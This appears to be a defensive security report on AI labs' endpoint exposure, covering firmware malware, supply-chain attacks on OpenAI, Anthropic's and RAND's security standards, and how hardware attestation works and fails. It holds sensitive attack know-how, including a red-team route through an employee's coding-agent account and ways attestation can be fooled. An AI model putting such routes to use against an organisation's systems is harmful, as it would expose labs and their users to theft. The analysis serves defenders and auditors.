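CosmicStrand also shows how easily evidence can be overlooked. Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth* notes that the Chinese company Qihoo360 reported an earlier variant in 2017, but most Western security firms took no notice. Kaspersky's researchers asked what the attackers must be using today if they already had this rootkit in 2016.

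Leaks independently suggest that at least some of the best-equipped attackers had firmware malware before defenders found any in use. ESET's 2018 report mentions a firmware implant in files stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software. It also mentions one for Macs in the "Vault7" documents, which WikiLeaks published and said came from the CIA. When the report came out, nobody had published a confirmed victim of either tool.

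The public record also depends heavily on two companies, ESET and Kaspersky, and on the computers that run their software. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024, so its scanner is unlikely to be on an American AI lab's laptops. Neither company's published cases include a Linux cluster or a server management controller (BMC). An Iranian security company, Amnpardaz, described iLOBleed, an implant in the firmware of HP's BMCs, in December 2021. Few people have looked for implants in these systems, so the shortage of published cases is weak evidence that such implants are rare.

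Firmware malware is probably uncommon even among state hackers, and a lab worried mainly about criminals can give it a low priority beyond installing updates. A lab that expects a foreign intelligence service should take it more seriously, at least on the servers that hold model weights and the laptops of the few people who can reach them. If the lab finds that service's hackers on one of these machines, it shouldn't assume that reinstalling the operating system has removed them.

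### AI-found flaws and slow updates

In 2026 AI models found a serious flaw that people had overlooked for 18 years in EDK II, an open-source project that most hardware makers use to build their UEFI firmware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-based system found the flaw in May. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working from the code alone.

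The flaw affects computers that load their operating system over a network, as companies often do when they set up many servers at once. Without a password, an attacker who can reach a server during this short startup period can crash it and, if they know its firmware version, may be able to run their own code before the operating system loads. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on.

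The danger to an AI cluster comes from an intruder already on the network its servers boot from. The attacker's code runs only once, but it could install other malware that runs at every boot, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica summary. ThreatRoundup had seen no reports of real attacks by 2 December, although exploit code was already public (*Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug*, 2026).

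Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare. But in September AMI published a proposed fix that described the problem, and the EDK II project issued a public warning on 22 October. A skilled attacker can often work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its fix. Many servers still had not received a fix in December, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that fixes could take months to reach them.

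Firmware fixes are slow to reach servers because they pass through several companies. The EDK II project fixes the shared code, firmware suppliers such as AMI add the fix to their products, and each server maker adapts and tests it for each server model. The lab then has to install it and restart its machines. A lab with 10,000 servers that can safely update 200 a night would need 50 nights for this last step alone, while RAND's SL2 allows 21 days for updates to production systems.

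AI can shorten some of these steps. Anthropic's model also wrote a patch, tests for it and versions for older releases. The company's researchers checked these before sending the patch to the project. But the code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, even after researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024. AI also can't make a manufacturer release firmware for a server it no longer supports, or get a lab to interrupt a training run.

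Two companies' models found the same 18-year-old flaw within about four months, so other people with capable models could probably find similar ones, and some of them won't report what they find. Devices whose makers patch slowly will be most exposed, because each new flaw stays open longer. That applies to old servers, and even more to printers and cameras that may never get another update. When a lab buys equipment, it should ask how long the maker will supply firmware updates and how quickly it has delivered them before. While the lab waits for a fix, it can turn off network booting on machines that don't need it and keep the machines that do on a network that office computers can't reach.

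## What is publicly known about AI labs' exposure

In May 2026, malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices and copied credentials from the company's internal code repositories. This is the clearest public case of an AI lab losing data through its own devices. Three other incidents at OpenAI involved a staff forum, an employee's coding agent and a hidden recorder. As far as published accounts show, none of the four began at a printer or camera, and none led to the theft of model weights.

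Beyond these incidents, outsiders rely on what labs choose to disclose and what experts think attackers could do. Both suggest that employees' computers are a serious weakness, but neither can show how many of a lab's devices are poorly protected.

### The TanStack attack on OpenAI

TanStack is a collection of open-source components for building web applications. Developers download it through npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which distributed 84 malicious packages by abusing the project's publishing process. The malware searched for credentials in more than 100 places on developers' computers and build systems. It also spread by itself to other packages its victims maintained, so a lab that publishes packages could pass the malware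 on to its own users.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware got into some of the code repositories the two employees could open and copied "only limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had used the stolen credentials or compromised customer data, production systems or intellectual property. It isolated the affected machines, ended login sessions, replaced the credentials and hired an outside forensics firm.

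The repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Windows, macOS and phones use these certificates to confirm who made an app, so a thief might have used them to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign of this but replaced the certificates. The infection of two devices therefore meant that everyone using OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, had to update them by 12 June, 30 days after the company's announcement.

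OpenAI had not finished installing a defence against this kind of attack. It had sped up work on new protections after an earlier supply-chain attack involving Axios, a JavaScript library. One protection stops developers' computers from downloading a package until it has been public for a minimum time. The two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

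That claim is plausible. If the minimum is three days and researchers find and remove a malicious package after six hours, a computer that follows the rule never downloads it. The rule fails against malware that nobody notices for a week, and it delays security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

Another of OpenAI's new protections, software that checks where a package came from, might have helped less. Paganini reports that the malicious packages carried valid attestations under SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. The hackers had hijacked the genuine release process, so the attestations correctly recorded where the malicious code came from.

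OpenAI's account is first-hand and fairly specific, but it leaves out when the malware first ran, how many repositories it reached and how many other devices were still waiting for the new settings. The company did not name the forensics firm or publish the firm's findings. Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's statements, such as the replacement of the certificates, but not its claim that the hackers took no other code. The reliability of that claim depends on how complete OpenAI's logs are.

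The malware spread to whoever installed the packages, and nothing in either account suggests that the hackers singled out OpenAI. The attack still got into the internal repositories of one of the best-funded AI labs. A spy with the same access might have ignored the credentials and copied the code.

### Three other incidents at OpenAI

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

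The newspaper did not identify the device or account the hacker used to get in, so little can be learned about endpoints from the case. It does show that an intrusion can stay out of the public record for more than a year, since the newspaper's report came about 15 months after the staff meeting. In the TanStack case, OpenAI had to explain to Mac users why their apps needed an update, but the theft of a forum discussion affects no customers and requires no such announcement.

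The second incident was a test by outsiders. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, started from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help, and the last part of their route was an employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading any of it. Coding agents now act with developers' credentials, so an intruder who controls the agent may not need the developer's laptop.

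Hacktron's test is a warning to people who hold any of the three views of defence. The researchers went through online accounts, so a complete device inventory and a perfect posture check on the employee's laptop would probably not have stopped them.

The third incident is the recorder that OpenAI found behind a conference-room television. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds details from the criminal complaint. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around 28 September, about two days before staff found it, and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room. The engineer prosecutors have charged was not authorized to enter the room, but cameras had filmed him near it on several earlier dates.

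If the allegations are true, OpenAI's office security did not keep an employee out of one of the company's most sensitive rooms, though staff found the recorder quickly. Blocking the television's USB port would have removed one place to attach a recorder, but the employee could have hidden a battery-powered one almost anywhere.

| Incident | Where it began | What the intruder obtained or reached | Main public source |
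|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forum, 2023 | Not public | Details of OpenAI's technology | Newspaper report |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Two employees' devices | Limited credentials from code repositories | OpenAI |
| Hacktron's test, 2026 | Flaw in a community forum | Access to the internal code repository | The researchers |
| Conference-room recorder, September 2026 | Allegedly, an employee inside the building | Unknown | Criminal complaint |

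All four cases involve OpenAI, but they are not evidence that it is less secure than its competitors. Its unusual prominence attracts hackers, researchers and journalists. A lab with no public incidents may have better security, or it may have noticed or disclosed fewer incidents.

### How much one employee's computer can reach

OpenAI engineers could open much of the company's research, according to five unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Staff also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

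Limiting who can read a project's code reduces the risk of exposure even if no laptop becomes more secure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of losing control of their laptop to an intruder. If all of them can read the code, the chance that a compromised laptop exposes it during the year is about 63 percent. If only 20 can read it, the chance is about 2 percent.

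The size and complexity of the monorepo may once have given OpenAI some protection, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful in it. AsiaOne points out that AI agents can now search that much material. An intruder with a few hours on an engineer's laptop could therefore learn more than was possible a few years ago.

OpenAI disputes how much the monorepo exposes, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor the critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to one person, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

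The five sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be out of date. But OpenAI did not deny having a monorepo, and Hacktron's researchers reached one. The disagreement is over what an engineer can learn from it. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing which projects are in the monorepo and how many people can open the separate repositories.

The employees who raised concerns came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. Both can be true, since a company can spend a lot on security and still reject measures that would slow its researchers down.

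### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's 2025 report on its Level 3 protections, the source for its bandwidth limits and two-party approval, also describes the attacks the company was preparing for. Anthropic lists six routes:

1. compromise of employees' laptops, phones and other devices, through malware, phishing or theft
2. attacks on suppliers, including software libraries and development tools
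3. physical attacks, such as breaking into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment
4. attacks on cloud services and servers that face the internet
5. expansion of limited access until it covers sensitive data
6. removal of the data.

Anthropic's list starts with employees' devices, but it follows the stages of an attack and does not rank the routes. The first four routes are ways in, the fifth covers movement inside the company and the sixth is the theft itself. Anthropic evidently takes employees' devices seriously, but it did not say they were the most likely way in.

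#### Measures for devices

The main new measure for employees' computers was allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs that the company has approved. If a researcher opens an infected attachment, the malware may then be unable to start. Anthropic says that allowlisting and its EDR software together block "less sophisticated malware". Malicious packages like those in the TanStack attack are harder to block this way, because they run inside programs that the company has approved because developers need them.

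Anthropic also manages its employees' laptops centrally, monitors the health of devices, controls which ones may connect and buys hardware only from vetted suppliers. Employees log in with physical security keys. The company uses several layers of physical security in its offices, manages guests and securely destroys old storage media. These are reasonable protections against most of the intrusions through developers' computers at other companies.

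The section on security measures does not mention printers or meeting-room equipment. Anthropic's controls on which devices may connect could cover them. Anthropic described only some of its more than 100 new controls, and readers can't tell whether an office printer there can exchange data with a researcher's laptop.

Anthropic's next steps included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Any large organisation has some. An engineer may need an unapproved program for an urgent experiment, or an old machine may not support the monitoring software. OpenAI's two unprotected devices show why the number of exceptions matters, but Anthropic did not say how many it has.

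#### Attackers the standard leaves out

Anthropic designed these protections against criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excluded states that target the company specifically, and insiders who have access, or can request access, to systems that process the weights. This aim is narrower than that of RAND's SL3, which covers attacks by a senior member of the research team.

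Anthropic's standard would not cover several of the intruders in the best-documented breaches. The North Korean hackers who targeted Safe's developer worked for a state and had chosen their victim, and the Russian group that entered offices through a printer and a phone probably had too. Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop such groups, though measures such as managed laptops would still have hindered them.

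Anthropic left them out because of the standard's purpose, which is to keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, away from people who lack them. It expected tests to confirm that a stolen model would add little to what a capable state could already do. This reasoning works for weapons, but a state might also steal a model to catch up in AI, and the standard was not designed around that risk. The standard was also written to protect model weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme covers other intellectual property, but describes that only briefly.

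The report is more than 18 months old, so Anthropic's defences may have changed considerably. It still shows what the company thought it needed in May 2025, but not how well the measures worked. For instance, the share of employees in security or related roles, 5.2 percent, measures effort, and a lab could meet any staffing target and still have hundreds of unprotected devices.

### What RAND's experts think attackers could do

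RAND's 2026 study is the most systematic collection of expert judgement on how outsiders could steal research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The specialists judged which attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and whether the proposed defences were adequate. The study team combined their answers with a review of published cases and its own experience.

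#### Employees' devices and careless conversations

The study lists endpoint compromise among the "primary threats" to insights, because researchers' laptops hold code and documents. It therefore recommends keeping such material on fewer devices and protecting those devices.

The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail, getting a spy hired and drawing information out of an employee in conversation. They also thought staff giving away secrets by accident at conferences or social events was a major risk, and no improvement to laptops or printers would prevent such slips.

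They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. They considered tampering with hardware before it reaches the lab much harder for the weaker attackers, because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers. For a lab worried mainly about criminals, this supports fixing software and credentials before inspecting chips.

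#### Measures at each level

The study's security levels for insights add the following device and room measures to those RAND had already set for weights.

| Insight level | Employees' computers | Offices and other devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EDR software on key devices | No addition |
| 2 | Encrypted disks; central management of mobile devices; only approved browser extensions | Secure disposal of hardware |
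| 3 | No personal devices for AI research; no removable storage; deep inspections of the most sensitive machines | Divided networks; protection against watching through windows |
| 4 | Frequent replacement of hardware; no coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems | No outside devices in secure research areas; detection of unknown connected devices; sound-isolated rooms |
| 5 | No remote work on insights | Physical protection of the highest grade |

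Several of these measures correspond to weaknesses in the OpenAI incidents. Level 2 limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. If the five sources in AsiaOne's story are right, OpenAI's monorepo once fell short of this, though other parts of the company may have met it. The restriction on coding assistants at level 4 might have blocked part of Hacktron's route, but it would be a heavy sacrifice for a company whose engineers rely on them.

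Searching for unknown connected devices comes only at level 4. This fits the evidence from breaches, in which attackers seldom got in through office devices. A lab could still adopt the measure earlier, since it costs much less than a sound-isolated room and helps complete the inventory that RAND expects at SL2 for weights.

The experts disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that sound-isolated rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those who had worked in intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. Intelligence veterans may know of operations that never became public, which would justify their concern, but they may also overestimate how often such operations happen. The dispute matters more for meeting-room screens and cameras than for printers.

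#### How far to trust the ratings

The experts answered yes or no to whether attackers could carry out each attack, and the study converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. If 18 of the 20 experts thought an amateur could exploit an exposed password, that attack would get a high score even if all 18 expected it to happen only once in ten years. The scores therefore measure agreement about feasibility, and a lab can't read them as the probability of an attack.

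Twenty people is also a small group, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not inspect any lab's devices. They write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a guess. They also took comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. AI companies know their own systems best, but they have a stake in which measures they are expected to adopt.

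Two events since the workshop fit some of the experts' warnings. The TanStack attack combined a compromised software package with credentials left in code repositories, and the experts had considered both within an amateur's reach. They also warned that internal AI tools might reveal information to staff not authorized to see it. In the recorder case, AsiaOne reports an allegation that the engineer used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Two cases are too few to validate a list of 44 attacks, but they suggest that the experts considered plausible ones.

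### Figures the public record lacks

OpenAI's TanStack post and Anthropic's report don't state how many devices each lab has, how many meet its security policy, or what happens when testers attack an ordinary office device. An outsider would need this information to compare the labs' exposure. Neither document includes the share of devices that can use hardware attestation to prove which software they started.

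Google has described its device inventory in more detail in its BeyondCorp publications, which also explain how it decides which devices to trust. Many of these publications are several years old, and they don't show how complete the inventory is today or whether Google's AI researchers work under stricter rules than its other staff.

Labs have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a full inventory would help intruders prepare for specific models of printer and laptop. Publishing a single percentage would be much less risky. If a lab announced that 97 percent of its laptops met its policy, an intruder would still not know which 3 percent did not, but customers and governments could see whether the figure was improving.

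Such a percentage would be misleading if the lab didn't know about all its devices. An auditor can estimate how many are missing by comparing the inventory with an independent scan of the network. Suppose the inventory lists 4,800 devices. The scan finds 4,500, of which 4,320, or 96 percent, are in the inventory. If the inventory also covers 96 percent of all the lab's devices, the total is 4,800 divided by 0.96, or 5,000. The inventory is then missing 200 devices. The scan found 180 of them, so about 20 were missed by both.

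This calculation assumes that the scan is as likely to find unregistered devices as registered ones. But an unregistered device may also be switched off or connected to a forgotten part of the network, so the real number would probably be higher. Neither method would find employees' home computers.

### What the coming audits could add

Outside auditors may soon be able to collect some of these figures. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

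How much the audits reveal about devices will depend on what the standards cover. If the standards focus on model testing and release, auditors may not examine laptops at all. If they include protection against theft, an auditor could compare the device inventory with a network scan, check a random sample of computers and count the exceptions to each rule. The auditor could also ask how long a new protection takes to reach every device, which would have exposed the gap at OpenAI before the TanStack attack.

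Auditors should inspect devices in use as well as written policies. Anthropic says that third-party audits of its initial plans for the Level 3 controls led to important improvements. Auditors can find a missing control by reviewing plans, but they have to inspect a laptop to find out whether the control works on it.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would work alongside OpenAI's teams, using the lab's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. If the testers start from an ordinary printer or a researcher's laptop, they could measure how far an intruder would get from each. The public would learn from this only if OpenAI published the results, including the attacks that succeeded.

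## How hardware attestation works and what it cannot show

An auditor can check a lab's laptops by collecting reports from software that runs on each one. The reports will show which laptops have missed an update, but an intruder who controls a laptop may be able to make the software send whatever report he wants. With hardware attestation, the report comes from a chip that the laptop's other software can't control.

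### How a laptop gets access

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Engineers usually call it RFC 9334. It defines three main roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, the verifier checks the report, and the relying party uses the result to decide what the device may do. When a researcher tries to open a code repository on a laptop, the laptop is the attester, the lab's attestation service is the verifier, and the system that controls access to the repository is the relying party.

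Attestation depends on a private key that only the laptop's security chip holds. The chip's maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, so the verifier can tell that a signature comes from a genuine chip. The verifier also needs a list of the lab's own machines, because every other laptop of the same model has a similar certificate.

The laptop then gets access in six steps:

1. As the laptop starts, each component measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the component's code.
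2. The chip combines the measurements into a running value. Software can add a measurement to this value but can't overwrite it.
3. When the laptop requests access, the verifier sends it a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the running value with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.
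6. The relying party receives the result and allows, limits or refuses access.

The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, so the chip has recorded a malicious boot loader's hash before that code can do anything to hide itself. But nothing measures the first component. This component is called a root of trust because all the later checks rely on it working correctly, so manufacturers try to put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

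The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report. Without it, he could save a good report on Monday, alter the firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. However, the number only shows when the chip signed the report. If a laptop started on Monday and requests access on Friday, the verifier gets a report signed on Friday that contains measurements from Monday's startup.

The repository's access system can forward each laptop report to the verifier, or the laptop can get a signed result from the verifier and present it to several services. The second method needs fewer checks, but the result can go out of date. If it is valid for eight hours, someone who restarts the laptop with altered firmware ten minutes after the check may keep access for most of the working day.

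The final step is easy to neglect. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several attestation standards, warns in its post *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs reports where nobody checks them.

### A worked example with three components

The chip updates its running value with this rule:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

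Real chips commonly use a hash function called SHA-256, whose results are 256 bits long. A toy version with three-digit numbers starts with the value 000. For each measurement, it multiplies the old value by 17, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits as the new value.

| Component | Normal measurement | Value after it | Measurement with altered boot loader | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
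| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 275 | 279 | 903 | 907 |
| Core of the operating system | 608 | 351 | 608 | 027 |

On the normal laptop, the boot loader's step is 17 × 412 + 275 = 7,279, which leaves 279. The operating system's step is 17 × 279 + 608 = 5,351, which leaves 351. On the altered laptop, the same two steps give 7,907 and 16,027, so the final value is 027. The operating system is identical on both laptops, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. The order also matters, since measuring the operating system before the boot loader on the normal laptop would give 679.

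The signed value should be 351, so 027 shows that something is wrong with the altered laptop. The laptop also sends a log of the individual measurements, which the verifier uses to identify the problem. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and gets 027, which confirms that the log matches the signed value. The log contains 903, which is not the measurement of any approved boot loader. If the intruder changes 903 to 275 in the log, the calculation gives 351, which doesn't match the signed 027.

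The log also saves a lot of work. A lab with six laptop models, four firmware versions for each, three boot loaders and five operating system versions could have 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 different final values. With logs, the verifier needs only 24 + 3 + 5 = 32 reference values.

Under the toy rule, an intruder could add a fourth measurement of 892 to bring 027 back to 351. With SHA-256, a real hash function, there is no known practical way to find such a measurement, and guessing at random would take around 10<sup>77</sup> attempts.

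Attestation records whatever ran and leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the machine. Unlike Secure Boot, it doesn't block components from running. The two work well together. On a computer with the leaked PKfail test keys, for example, Secure Boot might accept an intruder's boot loader, but the boot loader's measurement would still differ from those the verifier expects.

### Forms for different devices

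#### PCs and Macs

Most recent business PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which is either a separate chip or a protected part of the processor. It holds the private key and several running values for different parts of start-up. In a process called measured boot, the firmware and boot loader send measurements to the TPM because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it does not take them itself. A lab that buys PCs with TPMs also has to set up a verifier and maintain the reference values before it benefits from attestation.

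Apple's version, Managed Device Attestation, involves much less work for the lab. The lab's management server sends a random number to a Mac or iPhone, and the device uses its Secure Enclave, a protected part of the processor, to prove its identity to Apple. Apple's servers return a certificate containing details such as the serial number and operating system version. The lab can then be confident that a Mac requesting access to its network is one it owns. But the lab relies on Apple's judgement of the device, because it doesn't receive measurements it could check itself.

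#### Small devices

A TPM can be too expensive or too large for a sensor or a simple controller. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs only a secret in the chip and a small amount of fixed code. At start-up, that code combines the secret with a hash of the firmware to calculate a new secret. It then blocks access to the original secret until the next restart and passes the new one to the firmware, which uses it to create keys. If someone changes the firmware, the device gets different keys.

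This makes DICE useful after a manufacturer fixes a serious flaw. An intruder who exploited the old firmware may have copied its keys, but can't use them to sign for the fixed version. The verifier can therefore tell whether a device has installed the fix, even if the old firmware could have sent false reports.

#### Components inside a server

A server contains network cards, disks and AI accelerators, many of which have their own processors and firmware. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, and give the example of a large router in which one main part collects reports from the others and sends them to the verifier. If a lab checks only the server's main firmware, it may miss malware in a network card.

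The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a common standard for these internal checks. The server can use it to request a network card's certificate and signed measurements before trusting the card with data, and to set up an encrypted connection with the card. According to the Trusted Computing Group, new AI accelerators support connections that end inside a protected virtual machine, so the server's main operating system can carry the data but not read it.

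Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can put inside processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and uses DICE to create its keys. Outside engineers can look for flaws in the public design, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it.

#### Keys and sessions bound to a device

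A key bound to a device never leaves that device's security chip. An intruder can copy a password or an ordinary key file and use it anywhere, but can use a bound key only through the device itself. Physical security keys and many passkeys, which replace passwords, work this way.

A website can also bind a login session to a device. The browser creates a key in the security chip when the user signs in, and the website issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser has to sign a message with the key. A thief who copies the cookie can therefore use it on another computer only until it expires. Google developed this method for Chrome and calls it Device Bound Session Credentials. It does not stop malware that stays on the laptop.

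A bound key shows that a request comes from the same device as before, but not what software that device is running. A lab that wants to know both also needs attestation.

### What printers and cameras offer

Office printers and cameras usually support only parts of this.

| Form | Best suited to | On printers and cameras today |
|---|---|---|
| TPM and measured boot | PCs and servers | Some business models contain a TPM, mostly to protect keys |
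| Apple's device attestation | Macs, iPhones and iPads | Not available, though an Apple TV in a meeting room can use it |
| DICE | Small devices | Suitable in principle, but buyers can seldom use it |
| SPDM | Parts inside a server | Not normally available |
| Caliptra | Data-centre chips | Not available |
| Keys bound to the device | Laptops, phones and other devices with a secure chip | Available on some models, for example to hold a network certificate |

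Many business-grade devices check their own firmware. HP's business printers, for instance, can detect damaged start-up code and restore a clean copy. The camera maker Axis gives its devices an identity key in protected hardware. Such features make intrusion harder, but a self-check happens entirely inside the device, and the lab typically gets no signed list of measurements that its own verifier could compare with reference values.

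A protected network certificate can't replace attestation, because 802.1X checks only a device's identity. A lab that requires attestation from every device would have to replace most of its printers and cameras or grant them exceptions, so putting those devices on a separate network is still the cheaper protection.

### What a passing report leaves open

#### Malware that arrives after start-up

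If a laptop starts normally and its owner later runs a malicious program, the start-up measurements stay the same, so the laptop still passes attestation. Restarting the laptop may not expose the program either, because measured boot normally covers the firmware, the boot loader and the core of the operating system, but not the programs that the user opens later.

Linux can also measure each program as it opens. That is practical on a server that runs the same few programs for months. On a developer's laptop it could produce thousands of new measurements, many of them from programs the developer had just written, and the verifier would have no reference values for them.

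#### Flaws in approved software

A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show whether it is safe. A server running official firmware with the 18-year-old EDK II flaw would have matched its reference values, because the flaw was part of that firmware.

Attestation becomes more useful once someone finds a flaw, because the lab can then remove the flawed version from its reference values, and every machine still running it will fail the next check. This is simpler than adding old boot loaders to Secure Boot's deny list, since the lab changes one central list instead of the firmware settings on each computer.

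The Trusted Computing Group adds that one bad software update can make a whole fleet unsafe, even if the hardware is trustworthy. It suggests tying each hash to an independent audit, or publishing the software along with a permanent public record of every version in use. Such a record makes it much harder for an operator to install a malicious version and later deny it, but it can't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

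#### Bad reference values

If an intruder alters a supplier's firmware before the supplier calculates the hash, the verifier will treat the malicious version as the correct one. The same thing can happen when a lab records the reference values itself, if the machine it believed to be clean was already compromised.

Every firmware update changes a measurement, so healthy laptops start to fail attestation if the supplier doesn't publish the new expected value. Staff who need those laptops may then approve unfamiliar values without investigating them. The IETF is working on a standard format in which suppliers could publish their values, but the specification, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in early 2026.

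False failures are especially expensive in an AI cluster. Suppose a lab checks 10,000 servers, one of which has altered firmware, and 0.1 percent of the healthy ones fail by mistake. About eleven servers then fail, but only one is compromised. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a wrong result can condemn hardware worth millions, and that large AI computers need almost every component to work. If most failures are mistakes, operators will be tempted to put the failed machines back into service.

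#### Reports from the wrong machine and false verdicts

An intruder could also try to pass off a healthy laptop's report as coming from their own computer. The random number doesn't prevent this if the intruder can get the healthy laptop to sign it. The lab therefore has to tie each report to the device's connection, for example by having the chip sign a key that belongs to that connection.

The verifier is also a target, like the decision engine in a zero-trust system. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the verifier's rules for judging reports need protection, and they note that the reports reveal which devices run weak firmware. A database of these reports would help an intruder choose a target, so a lab should guard it as carefully as its other security records.

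#### Physical attacks on the chip

Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections for the key that range from ordinary separation between programs to special hardware that resists physical attack. Some manufacturers create the key outside the chip and copy it in, so a thief at the factory might get it before the device is sold. Having the chip create the key itself and never release it avoids that risk.

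Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine, in an area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Customers use attestation to confirm that their program is running in a genuine TEE before they send it any data. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on widely used processors and, in some cases, obtain attestation keys and produce false attestation reports. There is no public evidence that thieves have used these attacks against an AI lab.

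The risk from such an attack depends on who has physical access to the servers. A remote intruder on a researcher's laptop gains nothing from it. The risk is far greater when a lab's model runs in another company's building, because attestation is then supposed to protect the weights from the people who run the building.

### Checking machines while they run

Continuous attestation collects new evidence at regular intervals to try to catch malware that arrives after start-up. MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit research organisation, released a draft framework for it on 16 July 2026 with the University of Kansas and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary.

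The draft *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current attestation wrongly assumes a program stays as it was at start-up. A program that passes could later load unauthorised code or begin sending out data. The draft proposes collecting evidence in three layers. The platform layer covers the trusted execution environment (TEE) and its firmware, and the image layer covers the identity of the approved application. The runtime layer covers what happens after start-up, including changes to the core of the operating system and the behaviour of running programs.

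Each layer gets a result of pass, alert or fail. The organisation's access system can respond to a failure by blocking the machine's traffic or withdrawing its access to encryption keys. Withdrawing the keys would not be enough for a server that is running a model, because the server has already decrypted the weights and holds them in memory. The lab would also have to cut the server's connections or shut it down.

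Spina and colleagues put the software that checks the evidence inside the TEE or right beside it. Checking the core of an operating system can involve gigabytes of data, which would be impractical to send across a network every few minutes. Keeping the data there also protects its privacy. But the lab then receives a signed result instead of the raw evidence, so it depends more on the checking software.

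The interval between checks limits what they can prevent. With a check every ten minutes and a connection of 10 megabits a second, an intruder could copy up to 750 megabytes before the next check. Like bandwidth limits, continuous attestation therefore protects model weights better than research insights, which take up far less space. It also works only if the checks recognise the intrusion, and someone who uses a researcher's account to run approved programs might never fail a check.

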